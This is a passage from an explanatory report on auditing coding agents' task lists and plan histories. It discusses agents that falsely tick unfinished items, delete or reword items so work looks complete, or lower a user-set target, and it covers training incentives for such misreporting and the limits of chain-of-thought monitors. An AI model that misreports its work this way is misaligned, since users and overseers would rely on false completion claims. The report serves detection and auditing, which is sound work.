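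The FTC's test for deceiving consumers transfers quite well to task lists. It covers any claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The test doesn't require intent, though evidence of intent can help to show that a claim was material. A user who merges code because the agent marked the tests as finished has relied on a material claim, and the code is just as risky whatever the agent's reasons were.

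Some recent work on agents avoids the argument by choosing another word. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define overclaiming by comparing an agent's final response with the evidence in its own context, without inferring intent. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, speak of "completion unfaithfulness" and define it with two yes-or-no judgments. φ_exec is 1 if the log supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and φ_report is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is unfaithful when

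φ_exec < φ_report,

that is, when it claims a success that the log doesn't support. If the agent used a substitute source and clearly said so, the report can still be faithful. This definition concerns final reports and wouldn't detect an agent that rewrote its original plan but reported the finished work accurately.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition of intent by Ward and colleagues that doesn't require reading an agent's mind. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one policy over another. To apply this to the deleted documentation item, researchers would ask what the agent would have done if the user were going to believe the work was complete anyway. If the agent would then have had no reason to delete the item, it deleted the item to create that belief. A single log shows only what the agent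 did in the situation it was in, so researchers would have to run the task again under altered conditions to find out.

Patterns across many runs can give weaker evidence. Shkolnikov proposes using the scores a model assigns to its possible answers to compare two kinds of falsehood: denying an insider trade that took place, which protects the model's gains, and admitting to a trade that never happened, which doesn't. A rough equivalent for task lists would be to count unfinished items that the agent ticked and finished items that it left unticked. An agent that often makes both mistakes is probably careless. It is more worrying if nearly all of an agent's mistakes make the work look more complete. But training could have produced that pattern without any intent to deceive, by giving the agent a general habit of ticking items at the end of a job.

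In Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open-weight models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the proposed mechanism. Other tests gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer, so he doesn't rule out deception. The paper is a single-author preprint whose experiments used guessing games and simulated stock trading, so it provides little evidence about how often coding agents deceive.

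For an audit of a single run, "misleading" is usually a better word than "deception". An auditor can establish from the record that an edit left a false impression, but most readers will take "deception" as a claim about motive.

### What visible reasoning can add

Some logs also include the model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. If an agent wrote "the documentation isn't done, but I'll remove the item so the list looks complete" just before deleting the item, that would be strong evidence that it knew what it was hiding. Reasoning can also help clear an agent, for example by identifying an observation from much earlier in the run that prompted an otherwise unexplained edit.

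An innocent explanation is weaker evidence than such an admission, because the model may have given a plausible reason that had little to do with why it made the edit. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this kind of after-the-fact rationalisation among the causes of unfaithful reasoning. It also finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, although Anthropic and OpenAI each report some. So an auditor usually can't look up how far to trust a given model's reasoning.

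Which text the auditor has also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes among the raw reasoning, a summary released by the provider, and an explanation written for the user. A summary may remove hesitation and backtracking, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The auditor could need those hesitations to tell whether the agent doubted that an item was finished.

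A monitor can have all the relevant text, including the raw reasoning, and still misjudge it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some computer code, another model's reasoning about its security, that model's answer and the reference answer. The jury had to grade each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. On 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B, its grades were right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models whose analyses it graded, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human annotators with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so the task wasn't hopeless. The study was small, and security flaws are probably harder to judge than most edits to a task list.

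Asking the agent about an edit afterwards gives weaker evidence still. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a game in which a model is asked to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and answer only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model says "7". That doesn't show that it had chosen 7 earlier, because the question changed the text from which it generated the answer. Similarly, an agent asked why it deleted an item may reconstruct a sensible reason from the log, as an outside reader could. Reasoning recorded before the edit at least existed when the agent made the change.

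### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Before a clinical trial begins, its investigators are supposed to list the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, in a public register with dated entries. Otherwise, they could measure many outcomes and report only the favorable ones, which makes a reported difference more likely to be due to chance. Replacing registered outcomes without saying so is called outcome switching.

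Investigators may still change their outcomes. Under the CONSORT guidelines (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), they should report important changes made after a trial has started, with the reasons. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives an example in which deaths were rarer than expected, so the trial as planned could not have reached a reliable answer. The monitoring board discovered this without seeing which patients had received which treatment. The steering committee then kept death as a main outcome and added a second one, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart disease. The published report explained all this, so it is a good model of an openly revised plan.

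Many trial reports don't disclose changes to their main outcomes. The same document cites two comparisons of trial protocols with published papers, covering 150 trials in total. Main outcomes differed in 62% of the trials in one comparison and 40% in the other, and none of the 150 papers mentioned a change.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) audited every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, a researcher found the outcomes specified before the trial began, using the protocol if one was available and otherwise the register, including its archived versions. A second researcher checked the comparison with the published paper, and a senior colleague repeated it. This took one to seven hours per trial. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, and didn't judge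 whether the stated reason was good.

Papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. Only about 14% of new outcomes came with the required declaration. Discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) needed a correction, and the team wrote to the journals about each one.

| Journal | Trials audited | Letters sent | Letters published | Response |
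|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | Published the letters online, with a critique of the audit |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | Published both online and corrected one trial |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | Objected that the letters were repetitive and lacked detail |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | Published most, after an average of 150 days, and gave no view of its own |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | Said that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT |

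Some editors defended changing the outcomes. The *Annals* editors wrote that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship", because the original choices may prove to be poor ones. This is a fair point about planning, but the auditors had already allowed for it by accepting every declared change. The *New England Journal* said that it lacked space for all the registered outcomes, but papers had reported many unregistered ones. It also said that readers could compare the documents themselves, which expects a lot of readers because the comparison took the auditors a long time.

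The audit allowed different wording but treated different measurement times as different outcomes. In one dispute, the *New England Journal* editors mistook a result from the fourth week of treatment for the registered outcome, which was to be measured four weeks after treatment ended. An auditor of task lists can make the same mistake with a reworded item, since two descriptions may share most of their words and still require different work.

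A companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), analyses responses from 20 trial teams. Eight clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three said they should have updated the register afterwards to match the published outcomes. One team conceded that it had "failed to fully update the trial registry". But changing the register in this way would have concealed the switch. An agent does something very similar when it discovers a mismatch between its plan and its work and tries to fix it by editing the plan.

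One team objected that the audit also caught people who had merely left something out of a register entry. That may well be true, and the audit wasn't designed to distinguish them from people who had picked favourable results. The letters contained nothing about motive, and Goldacre and colleagues called the investigators' incorrect replies "inaccurate" because they couldn't know whether the writers had misunderstood the rules or were defending themselves. The audit's facts hold up well, as feedback revealed only two coding errors among 756 discrepancies. However, the description of the correspondence is one side's account, and the trials all came from five prominent journals. *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since replaced the version of the guidelines that the audit applied.

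### Where the comparison fails

Trials and agent tasks differ most in how results should affect the plan. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls changing a trial's outcome measure "much more problematic" when the investigators have seen which treatment is doing better, because they may then choose a measure that favors it. A coding agent, however, is supposed to revise its plan in response to results, and a rule against doing so would stop it from responding to a failed test.

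The comparison with an investigator who switches outcomes after seeing the results works better for standards of success. Suppose the plan says that a page must load within two seconds. The agent measures three seconds, changes the item to "within four seconds" and marks it done. The measurement came before the edit, but this makes the edit more suspicious, because the agent moved the target to fit a result it had already seen. The agent may change how it tries to make the page faster, but if the user set the limit, only the user can relax it.

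A trial's registered outcomes are more like the user's request than like the items on an agent's task list, because most items are only means to an end. An agent that adds a test or replaces one library with another doesn't need to declare the change as formally as a trial would declare a new outcome, unless the user specified the original item or approved the plan in detail. Declaring every change that formally would produce a long record of trivial changes, in which a missing feature would be easy to overlook.

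Finally, the audit's 87% describes published trials by human investigators. It can't be used to estimate how often agents rewrite their plans.

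## How coding agents write and update their task lists

The tool an agent uses to edit its task list partly determines how much an auditor can learn about the edit. Some tools send the whole list with every change, while others send only the change. Some let the agent mark an item as cancelled. Without that option, an agent that abandons an item can only mark it as done, remove it or leave it unchanged. Agents also have instructions about when to update the list, so an edit that looks suspicious may be one the agent was told to make.

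### What the tools send

Claude Code has two sets of task-list tools. The first is just TodoWrite, which the agent uses to resend the whole list at every update. The second has four tools: TaskCreate adds an item, TaskUpdate changes one, and TaskList and TaskGet read items back. Where task lists are available, Claude Code uses the four tools by default, but users can switch to TodoWrite by changing a setting.

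An agent calling TaskCreate gives the new item a subject, such as "Update the documentation". Claude Code then assigns the item an ID, which appears only in the call's result. Later calls to TaskUpdate use this ID to refer to the item and give its new status, which can be "deleted" as well as the usual three. Someone who saves only the agent's calls therefore has no record of which ID belongs to which subject. One of Anthropic's sample programs has this documented limitation. The log also keeps each call exactly as the model wrote it. If the model writes "task_id" instead of "taskId", Claude Code corrects the name before running the call but not in the log, so a search for "taskId" will miss that update.

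In Codex, the agent writes and updates its task list by calling a tool named update_plan. *add include-plan-tool flag and print it nicely*, an early change to Codex's code, shows that the call contains the plan, in which each item has a status, and an optional explanation, which Codex prints above the items. When the agent includes an explanation, an auditor can find the reason for a change in the same call as the change.

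The Agent Client Protocol is a standard for communication between agents and the programs that display their work, such as code editors. Each entry in a plan has a description, a priority and a status. The agent must send every entry in each update, and the receiving program must replace the old plan completely. Entries have no IDs, and there is no field for explaining a change. In the draft of version 1, the only statuses are pending, in progress and completed, so an agent can drop an entry only by leaving it out of the next update. Version 2 adds "cancelled" and allows custom statuses, so an agent could mark an entry as blocked.

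The version 1 draft also lets an agent send its plan as formatted text, with the location of a file that holds the plan. The receiving program displays the text and doesn't need to open the file. The text and the file could therefore differ, so an auditor who finds the file shouldn't assume that the user saw the same plan.

Tools with the same name can have different formats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), written for developers building their own agents, includes a sample tool also named update_plan, but its items have IDs and each call includes a "merge" setting. An auditor should check the fields in the logged calls before deciding what a missing item means.

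### The same edit in three formats

Suppose the list for the sign-up form has three items: add the length check, test short and long passwords, and update the documentation. The agent finishes the length check, starts on the test and drops the documentation. In simplified form, the calls might look like this:

```
Full list, as in Codex

{"plan": [
  {"step": "Add the length check", "status": "completed"},
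  {"step": "Test short and long passwords", "status": "in_progress"}]}

Changes by ID, as in Claude Code

{"taskId": "1", "status": "completed"}
{"taskId": "2", "status": "in_progress"}
{"taskId": "3", "status": "deleted"}

Merge by ID, as in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 guide

{"merge": true, "todos": [
  {"id": "step-1", "content": "Add the length check", "status": "completed"},
  {"id": "step-2", "content": "Test short and long passwords", "status": "in_progress"}]}
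```

The first and third calls contain the same two items but probably leave different lists. The first call removes the documentation item because the new list replaces the old one. The third probably keeps it. OpenAI doesn't define "merge", but the natural reading is that it updates the items in the call and leaves the others unchanged. To drop the documentation item, the agent would have to cancel it explicitly or send the two items with "merge" set to false.

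Rewording is easier to follow when items have IDs. If an agent changes "Test short and long passwords" to "Test short passwords" in a full list without IDs, the change looks the same as deleting one item and adding another. If the call gives the new wording under the old ID, the auditor can see that the agent narrowed an existing item. However, an agent can also reuse an ID for different work. It could put "Correct a typo in the heading" under the documentation item's ID and mark it finished, and a program that tracked only IDs and statuses would show the documentation item as finished.

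| Format | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | A readable copy of the whole plan at each update | Which old item became which new one, and any explicit sign of a deletion |
| Changes by ID | The identity of each item, and each deletion as a separate event | The meaning of a change, if the call that created the item is missing |
| Merge by ID | The identity of each item, along with its current wording | The rest of the list, which the auditor has to carry over from earlier calls |

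Full lists are easier to interpret when part of the log is missing, because each one makes sense by itself. A call that deletes item 3 means little if the reader can't find out what item 3 was. But deletions are easier to overlook in a full list, because the agent deletes an item just by leaving it out. A model that retypes a list of twenty items may do that by accident.

A single call lacks this information, but an auditor who has every call and its result can recover much of it, as the next section describes.

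### What agents are told to do with the list

Developers usually give an agent rules for keeping its task list. OpenAI's guide contains a sample set for GPT-5.1. Tech Dev Notes' *prompts/gpt_5_1_prompt.md*, a third-party copy of a file from Codex release 0.152.0, contains the instructions Codex gives the same model. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, puts its rules in the description of its list tool, write_todos.

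| Situation | OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.1 | Codex's prompt for GPT-5.1 | LangChain's write_todos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in progress | Exactly one at a time | Exactly one at a time | Several, if they are unrelated and can run in parallel |
| Ticking several items together | Not after the fact | Not after the fact, but allowed if a single pass completed every step | No, tick each one immediately |
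| Change of plan | Update the list before continuing | Update the list before continuing, and explain why | Add or delete future items, but leave completed ones alone |
| Blocked work | Cancel or defer it, with a brief reason | Try to resolve the problem, otherwise cancel or defer the item | Keep it in progress and add an item for the obstacle |
| Items no longer needed | Cancel them, with a brief reason | Cancel them | Remove them from the list entirely |
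| End of the work | Nothing pending or in progress | Every item completed, cancelled or deferred | Something in progress unless everything is completed |

Many of these rules help an auditor. If the agent ticks off each item right after finishing it, the auditor can look for the work just before the tick in the log. If the agent updates the plan before continuing, the edit will usually come before the action it describes.

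The Codex prompt gives inconsistent instructions about marking several items complete at once. It tells the agent not to "batch-complete multiple items after the fact" and to mark every item "in progress" first. But it also allows an agent that completes every step in a single pass to mark them all as completed. This makes some sense, since one edit to a file may finish three items, but the agent can't then obey every rule, because only one item may be in progress at a time. An agent that marks several items complete in one call may therefore be doing what the prompt allows.

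The requirement to mark an item as in progress first can also make a list misleading. If an agent finishes an item it never marked as started and then follows the rule literally, it marks the item as in progress, then as completed, and the log shows a start time later than the work. OpenAI's guide partly avoids this by allowing both changes in the same update when the work is "truly instantaneous", but this exception doesn't cover an hour of work that the agent forgot to record.

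Under another rule in OpenAI's guide, the agent should check before any substantial code change that the item in progress matches what it is about to do, and update the plan first if it doesn't. This weakens the test of whether an edit came before the action, because an edit made one call earlier may show only that the agent followed the rule. Under the same guide, the agent should also tell the user about changes of plan in its next update or final summary, and this disclosure is often more informative than the timing of the edit.

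The rules also affect what goes on the list. OpenAI's guide asks for two to five items that describe outcomes, and excludes routine operations such as "run tests". A list without a testing item is therefore normal under these rules. An item such as "add the length check" is supposed to include whatever checking the agent needs to do, so the list doesn't show whether the agent did that checking.

Under Codex's prompt, the agent sometimes has a reason to tick an item without testing it first. When the user has to approve commands, the agent should generally wait to run tests until the user is ready to finalise the work, because tests take time, though it may run them anyway if the task is about tests. It should also not reread a file after editing it, since the editing tool reports an error if the edit fails. An agent that ticks an item without running a test or rereading the file may therefore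 be following its instructions. The tick is still an untested claim, because a successful edit shows only that the file changed, not that the form now rejects short passwords.

Final messages can be uninformative for similar reasons. One sample prompt in OpenAI's guide tells the agent not to mention trying to build or test the code unless the user asked or a problem blocks the change. If a message written under this prompt doesn't mention tests, an auditor can't conclude that the agent ran none, or that any it ran passed.

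### Could "nothing pending" encourage false ticks?

Under the last rule in the table, which OpenAI's guide calls an "end-of-turn invariant", no item may be pending or in progress when the agent hands control back to the user. The agent has to complete each remaining item, or cancel or defer it with a brief reason.

An agent that follows the whole rule produces an accurate list. For example, if it can't update the documentation, it marks that item as deferred and explains why. The rule may also prevent omissions, since the agent has to look at every item before it stops. An agent without such a rule could finish the code, forget about the documentation and leave the item pending without explaining why.

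An agent may follow only the part that is easy to see, which is that nothing is left pending. A false tick achieves this as well as a deferral does, takes less writing, and fits better with the agent's other instructions. The same guide has a sample prompt that tells the agent to persist until the task is "fully handled end-to-end", and Codex's prompt tells it to stop only when it is sure that the problem is solved. Deferring an item can look like a failure to follow those instructions. A harness that checks only for pending items will accept either a false tick or a deferral.

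The pressure is probably greater when the tool has no way to cancel an item. If the only statuses are pending, in progress and completed, an agent that must close every item has to either mark the unfinished one as completed or remove it.

LangChain's rules are safer in this respect. The agent must never mark work as complete if it is partial, blocked or affected by unresolved errors, and must keep it in progress instead. A run can therefore end with an item visibly unfinished. But LangChain also tells the agent to remove irrelevant items from the list and doesn't ask for a reason. An agent that decides the documentation is no longer relevant can drop it without breaking the rules. OpenAI's guide would require the agent to mark the item "cancelled" and say why.

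This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that the rule causes false ticks. OpenAI says the techniques in its guide come from extensive internal testing, but gives no figures for false ticks with and without this rule. Neither the Codex prompt nor LangChain's tool description reports a test.

Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test by giving the same agent tasks in which one item is impossible, such as documenting a function that doesn't exist, under three conditions: with no rule about the end of the work, with the rule and a "cancelled" status, and with the rule but no such status. They would need to count false ticks, unexplained deletions and honest deferrals, because a change that halved false ticks by doubling unexplained deletions wouldn't be much of an improvement. If false ticks rose mainly in the third condition, adding a status would be a better remedy than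 dropping the rule.

### What training might add

Training can give an agent a habit of ticking off items that persists across runs, while instructions affect only the run that contains them. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores attempts at a task and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader scores how complete the work appears, an agent that ticks off unfinished items may score as well as one that finishes them.

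A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose one item is still unfinished at the end of an attempt. The agent gets 1 point if the job appears complete and *h* points if it honestly defers the item, where *h* is less than 1. The grader inspects the work with probability *q* and always notices a false tick when it does, in which case the agent loses *c* points. The expected score for a false tick is then

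(1 − *q*) − *qc*,

which is greater than *h* whenever

*q* < (1 − *h*) / (1 + *c*).

If an honest deferral earns half a point and there is no penalty for a false tick, a false tick scores higher on average than a deferral whenever the grader inspects fewer than half of the attempts. With a penalty of 1 point, this is true only if the grader inspects fewer than a quarter. Giving more credit for honest deferrals also discourages false ticks, but if that credit gets too close to 1 point, the agent has little reason to finish difficult items.

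The model does not cover graders that ignore the list. If the grader only runs hidden tests on the code, a false tick doesn't change the score. Training then gives the agent no direct incentive to falsify the list and no incentive to keep it accurate.

OpenAI's published material on GPT-5.1 doesn't settle which of these situations is closer to the truth. The guide says that OpenAI trained the model to keep users informed of its plans and decisions, so training at least partly shaped how the model reports on its work. It doesn't say how graders scored those reports, or whether they compared them with the work. The guide also says that GPT-5.1 sometimes stops before it reaches a complete solution on long tasks, and that instructions can correct this. Stopping early is equally consistent with training that rewarded apparent completion and training that rewarded short answers.

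Even a high rate of the false completion claims that Smyth and colleagues and Xu and colleagues define wouldn't show that training had rewarded such claims, since an agent may also misread a test result or lose track of its work. To find the cause, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different graders and compare their lists on the same tasks. The possibility that training favoured false ticks gives an auditor reason to check the ticks in a single run, but it doesn't show whether a particular tick is false.

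### The move away from written lists

Much of this matters less for the newest agents, because many no longer keep a task list by default. Anthropic supplies Claude Code's list tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Developers have to turn them on for every other model, including any that Claude Code doesn't recognise, and Anthropic recommends doing so only if an application reads the tool calls to log activity or show progress. These defaults apply from version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, so the same model may have the tools in an older installation but not in a newer one.

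Codex seems to have made a similar change after doing the opposite the year before. *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex's code that retains some of its history, includes a change dated 21 October 2025 in which an OpenAI developer made the planning tool always available. According to Vaughan, in *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In*, OpenAI reversed this on 31 August 2026, so users now have to turn on update_plan in a configuration file. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.152.0*, says the change reached users in v0.152.0 the next day.

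Both posts are by the same developer, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. His sample calls to update_plan also don't match the fields in Codex's earlier code, and a diagram in one post labels "enabled" as the default, contrary to the text. But he cites a numbered change in OpenAI's repository and gives the exact setting, so he is unlikely to be wrong about the main point. The copy of Codex's GPT-5.1 prompt from release 0.152.0 still lists the tool as available to the agent. This doesn't contradict him, because he says that Codex removes its planning instructions from the prompt when the tool is off.

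It is less clear whether the tool is still off by default. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the notes for versions 0.166.0 to 0.170.0, which OpenAI released between 29 October and 18 November 2026, and they don't mention update_plan. This is weak evidence that the default hasn't changed, because OpenAI could have restored the old one in a version before 0.166.0 or changed it without a note. For any particular run, the best evidence is the set of tools the harness offered the model.

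The two companies seem to have had different reasons. Anthropic considers a written list unnecessary for its newer models, whereas Vaughan attributes the change in Codex mainly to conflicts with other planning systems. Developers who connected Codex to trackers such as Linear or Jira found that the agent sometimes updated its own plan, sometimes the tracker and sometimes both, so the two no longer matched. In automated runs, where nobody was watching the display, the updates also used up text and tool calls for no benefit. An auditor who finds that an old Codex plan doesn't match a ticket should consider these inconsistent updates before suspecting that the agent rewrote either one.

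Turning off the tool removes a reminder that is useful in long runs. Vaughan says that Codex used the plan when it compacted a conversation, to help the model keep track of which steps it had finished. Turning off the tool also removes a possible source of error, because a step falsely marked as finished could survive compaction even though the evidence against it had dropped out of the model's context.

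If a project's instructions tell the agent to update the plan before marking a step complete, Codex keeps those instructions even when the planning tool is off, so the agent has no way to follow them. Vaughan warns that the agent may then stop writing updates without any error message. An auditor could easily mistake this for the agent abandoning its plan halfway through the project.

OpenAI's advice to developers has changed too. *Using GPT-6.2* gives no rules for a planning tool. Its sample prompts include instructions to account for every part of the user's request and to check, before stopping, that the work fully satisfies it. This is a better standard than a task list with nothing pending, because an agent can't shorten the user's request by deleting an item. But the prompts also include strong instructions to keep going until the work is finished, so they don't remove the pressure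 to claim success.

### What to treat as the plan when there is no list

When a log has no task list, an auditor should first check whether the agent had a list tool. If it did not, the missing list is not evidence of how carefully the agent worked. The log may still contain a plan elsewhere.

The strongest evidence of the original plan is a version that the user approved. In Codex's planning mode, the agent proposes a plan as ordinary text for the user to review before work begins. According to Vaughan, this plan doesn't come from update_plan, and when that tool is off, the plan stays as the user approved it while the agent works. It therefore doesn't show progress, but it is good evidence of what the user agreed to. The auditor should also check that the plan reached the agent that did the work. Codex lets a user approve a plan and then have a fresh session carry it out, and Releasebot's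 copy of the release notes for version 0.169.0 lists a bug fix that gives the new session the full plan. In earlier versions, an agent may have left out a step because it never saw that step.

If the user didn't approve a plan, the agent may have stated one in its first message. In its guide for GPT-5.1, OpenAI asks for a quick plan before the first tool call, covering the goal, the constraints and the next steps. Such a plan is often vague, so an auditor shouldn't treat every difference from it as a departure. For example, an agent that writes "I'll add the length check and update the tests" has committed to two results but not to which file it will edit first. The agent can amend this plan in later progress messages, and their timestamps show whether each amendment came before or after the work.

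The user may not see those later messages, however. According to one of the sample prompts in OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2, the application collapses earlier updates when it shows the final answer, so the answer has to make sense without them. If an agent announces partway through the work that it is dropping the documentation, then leaves this out of its final answer, an auditor can still find the disclosure in the log, but the user may miss it.

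Tickets in an external tracker can also serve as the plan if the project's instructions say so. Their history is then in the tracker, and the agent's log may contain only the calls that changed them. In Codex, a goal set by the user has its own status, separate from the plan, and the goal still works when update_plan is off. Marking the goal as complete is a claim that the whole job is done, but it gives no information about the parts.

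The model's visible reasoning is a weaker candidate for the agent's plan. A model may consider three approaches in its reasoning and choose the last, in which case the first two were never its plan. If the reasoning settles on an approach, it can help explain what the agent did next, but the user may not have seen it, so a reviewer can't assume the user relied on it.

An auditor should avoid inferring the plan from the actions. An agent that fixed the form and never touched the documentation would then seem to have planned only to fix the form and to have followed that plan perfectly. Like retroactive rewriting, this fits the plan to what the agent did. If the log contains no plan, it is better to record its absence and compare the work and the completion claims with the request. That comparison can still show that the agent left out the documentation or falsely said it was finished.

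## Reconstructing a plan's history from the log

When a log contains a plan, an auditor can rebuild each version of it and work out what the agent had done and learned by the time of each edit. It is best to start from the request, because someone who reads the final version of the plan first can easily see the rest of the log as a record of the agent carrying it out.

In outline, the procedure is:

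```
1  request   = the user's messages, in order
2  snapshots = the task list after each successful update

   for each snapshot and the one before it:
3      match the items: by ID, then by identical text,
           then by similar text and position
4      label each change: add, delete, reword, split,
           merge, reorder or status

5  timeline  = changes, actions, results and messages, in order

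   for each change:
6      reasons = earlier results and messages that bear on it
7      verdict = five_tests(change, reasons, timeline, request)
       if missing evidence could reverse the verdict:
           verdict = "cannot tell"
```

### The request and the snapshots

The auditor writes the request down as separate requirements, in the user's own words, and adds any later message that changes it. According to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation for a program that reads Claude Code's logs, the harness itself writes some of the messages in the user's role and flags them. An auditor who misses the flag might wrongly think that the user dropped a requirement.

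If the agent sends only changes, the auditor has to apply them one by one to rebuild each snapshot. Calls that returned an error don't count, because they probably left the list unchanged. Some harnesses also provide a second copy of the plan. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a planning prompt for a harness that shows the agent its current plan before every turn. If the log stores these reminders, the auditor can use them in place of a missing call.

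### Matching items across snapshots

If items have IDs, matching them is nearly mechanical, unless the agent has reused an ID. Without IDs, the auditor has to decide whether a deletion and an addition are one reworded item.

Git, the version-control system, has the same problem when someone renames a file. If one file disappears and another appears with similar contents (at least 50% similar by default), Git can report a rename instead of a deletion and a creation. It can also report a completely rewritten file as a deletion and a creation. Users can change the thresholds for both, since no single value suits every project.

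Items on a task list are much shorter than most files, so their wording is a poorer guide. A simple measure divides the number of words two items share by the number of distinct words in both:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose "run full suite" disappears from a list and "run account tests" appears. They share one word out of five, for a score of 0.2. But "add tests", which is also on the old list, shares one word out of four with the new item, for a score of 0.25. A program that chose the highest score would wrongly match the new item with "add tests". Matching identical items first prevents this, because "add tests" is still on the new list. Position also helps. If the last item disappears and a new one takes its place, the agent probably replaced it.

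A high score can also be misleading. "Run the full test suite" and "run the account test suite" score 0.67, but the second could be a small fraction of the work. It therefore helps to record which matches are uncertain and check whether the verdict depends on them. Often it doesn't. In this example, the full suite is no longer on the list whether the agent reworded that item or deleted it and added another.

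### Labelling the changes

| Label | Difference between the snapshots | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Add | A new item matches nothing on the old list | What prompted it, and whether the work came first |
| Delete | An old item has no match, or the agent marked it deleted | Whether the request still needs it |
| Reword | A matched item has different text | Whether the work would also satisfy the old text |
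| Split | Several new items replace one old item | Whether together they cover all of it |
| Merge | One new item replaces several old ones | Whether it still includes each of them |
| Reorder | The items are the same but their order differs | Whether any step now comes before one it depends on |
| Status | The text is the same but the status differs | Whether the log shows the work before a tick |

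One update can contain several changes, even to the same item. If an agent rewords an item and marks it complete in the same call, the auditor should record both changes, since no snapshot showed the new wording as unfinished work.

The auditor should also compare the first and last snapshots with the request, to catch changes that the agent made in stages.

Some planning systems avoid much of this guesswork by restricting edits. In *MetaDecomp* (2026), an agent revising its plan during a run can insert a step before or after an existing one, or replace an existing step with exactly one other. Each edit refers to an existing step, so a reader with the recorded edits could replay the plan's history without comparing text. But the agent can't delete, reorder or split steps, even when it has good reason to.

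*Plover* (2026), which describes an interface for steering agents that operate graphical software, also specifies that repairs should apply only to steps the agent has not yet carried out. Most task-list tools have no such rule, but an auditor can apply it afterwards by flagging every item that the agent reworded after doing the work.

### Putting everything on one timeline

The plan's history becomes useful once its changes are placed in order with the agent's actions. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, converts logs from different systems into a single format. Each event has a type and fields for its text, tool call, result, external effect and context. Another field links the event to others, for example by recording its parent step or the agent responsible. These links matter when several agents work at once, because timestamps alone don't show which agent knew what.

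Within one log file, the order of the records is usually a better guide than their timestamps. Apache SkyWalking's developers checked 26 compactions in the Claude Code logs on one development machine, and in every one the summary had a slightly earlier timestamp than the marker that comes before it in the file. They also found that Claude Code writes some records again before it resets the context, so an auditor should remove these duplicates before counting edits.

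Even an accurate timestamp may show only when someone recorded an event, not when it happened. heise online's *Events and timestamps* gives the example of a librarian who enters yesterday's loans this morning. Fluxicon's *Data quality problems in process mining and what to do about them* (2016) describes insurance staff who worked through claims at their desks and entered them in the computer system only at the end of the week. Their records were late but not necessarily false, and an agent's ticks can be late in the same way.

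An auditor can use a method from Oota and colleagues to connect logged actions with plan items. Their program removes any text from the plan that doesn't describe an action, then uses rules written for each benchmark to match the remaining steps to logged actions in order. It ignores extra actions between the steps, which makes sense for measuring whether an agent carried out its plan. An auditor looking for rewriting should record those extra actions, because an agent may later edit the plan to include them.

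The auditor then looks back from each change for an observation that could have prompted it. If the agent gave a reason, the auditor can check its details. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tests whether every file path, identifier and number in an agent's answer appears in some tool result, and the same test works for reasons. If an agent says that it abandoned a script because of an error in row 4,812, an earlier result should mention that row. This can expose an invented reason, but it can't show that a real error was why the agent changed its plan.

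### Two runs with the same final list

The following example is constructed. A user asks an agent to move user accounts to a new database table and pass the full test suite. The agent writes six items:

1. Read schema (the layout of the database)
2. Write migration (the code that creates the new table)
3. Copy rows by script
4. Update API (the interface that other programs use)
5. Add tests
6. Run full suite

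In both runs, the final list has "bulk import" as item 3 and "run account tests" as item 6, and every item is ticked. The agent resends the whole list at each update, without item IDs.

**Run A**

| Event | What happens | Item 3 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The agent writes the list | Copy rows by script | Run full suite |
| A2 | It reads the schema, writes the migration, and ticks items 1 and 2 | Copy rows by script | Run full suite |
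| A3 | It runs the script, which fails on an old date format | Copy rows by script | Run full suite |
| A4 | It changes item 3 and gives the date error as the reason | Bulk import | Run full suite |
| A5 | It imports the rows, checks the row count and ticks item 3 | Bulk import | Run full suite |
| A6 | It updates the API, adds tests, and ticks items 4 and 5 | Bulk import | Run full suite |
| A7 | It tries to run the full suite, which can't start because a payment server is unreachable | Bulk import | Run full suite |
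| A8 | It changes item 6 and gives the server error as the reason | Bulk import | Run account tests |
| A9 | It runs the account tests, which pass, and ticks item 6 | Bulk import | Run account tests |
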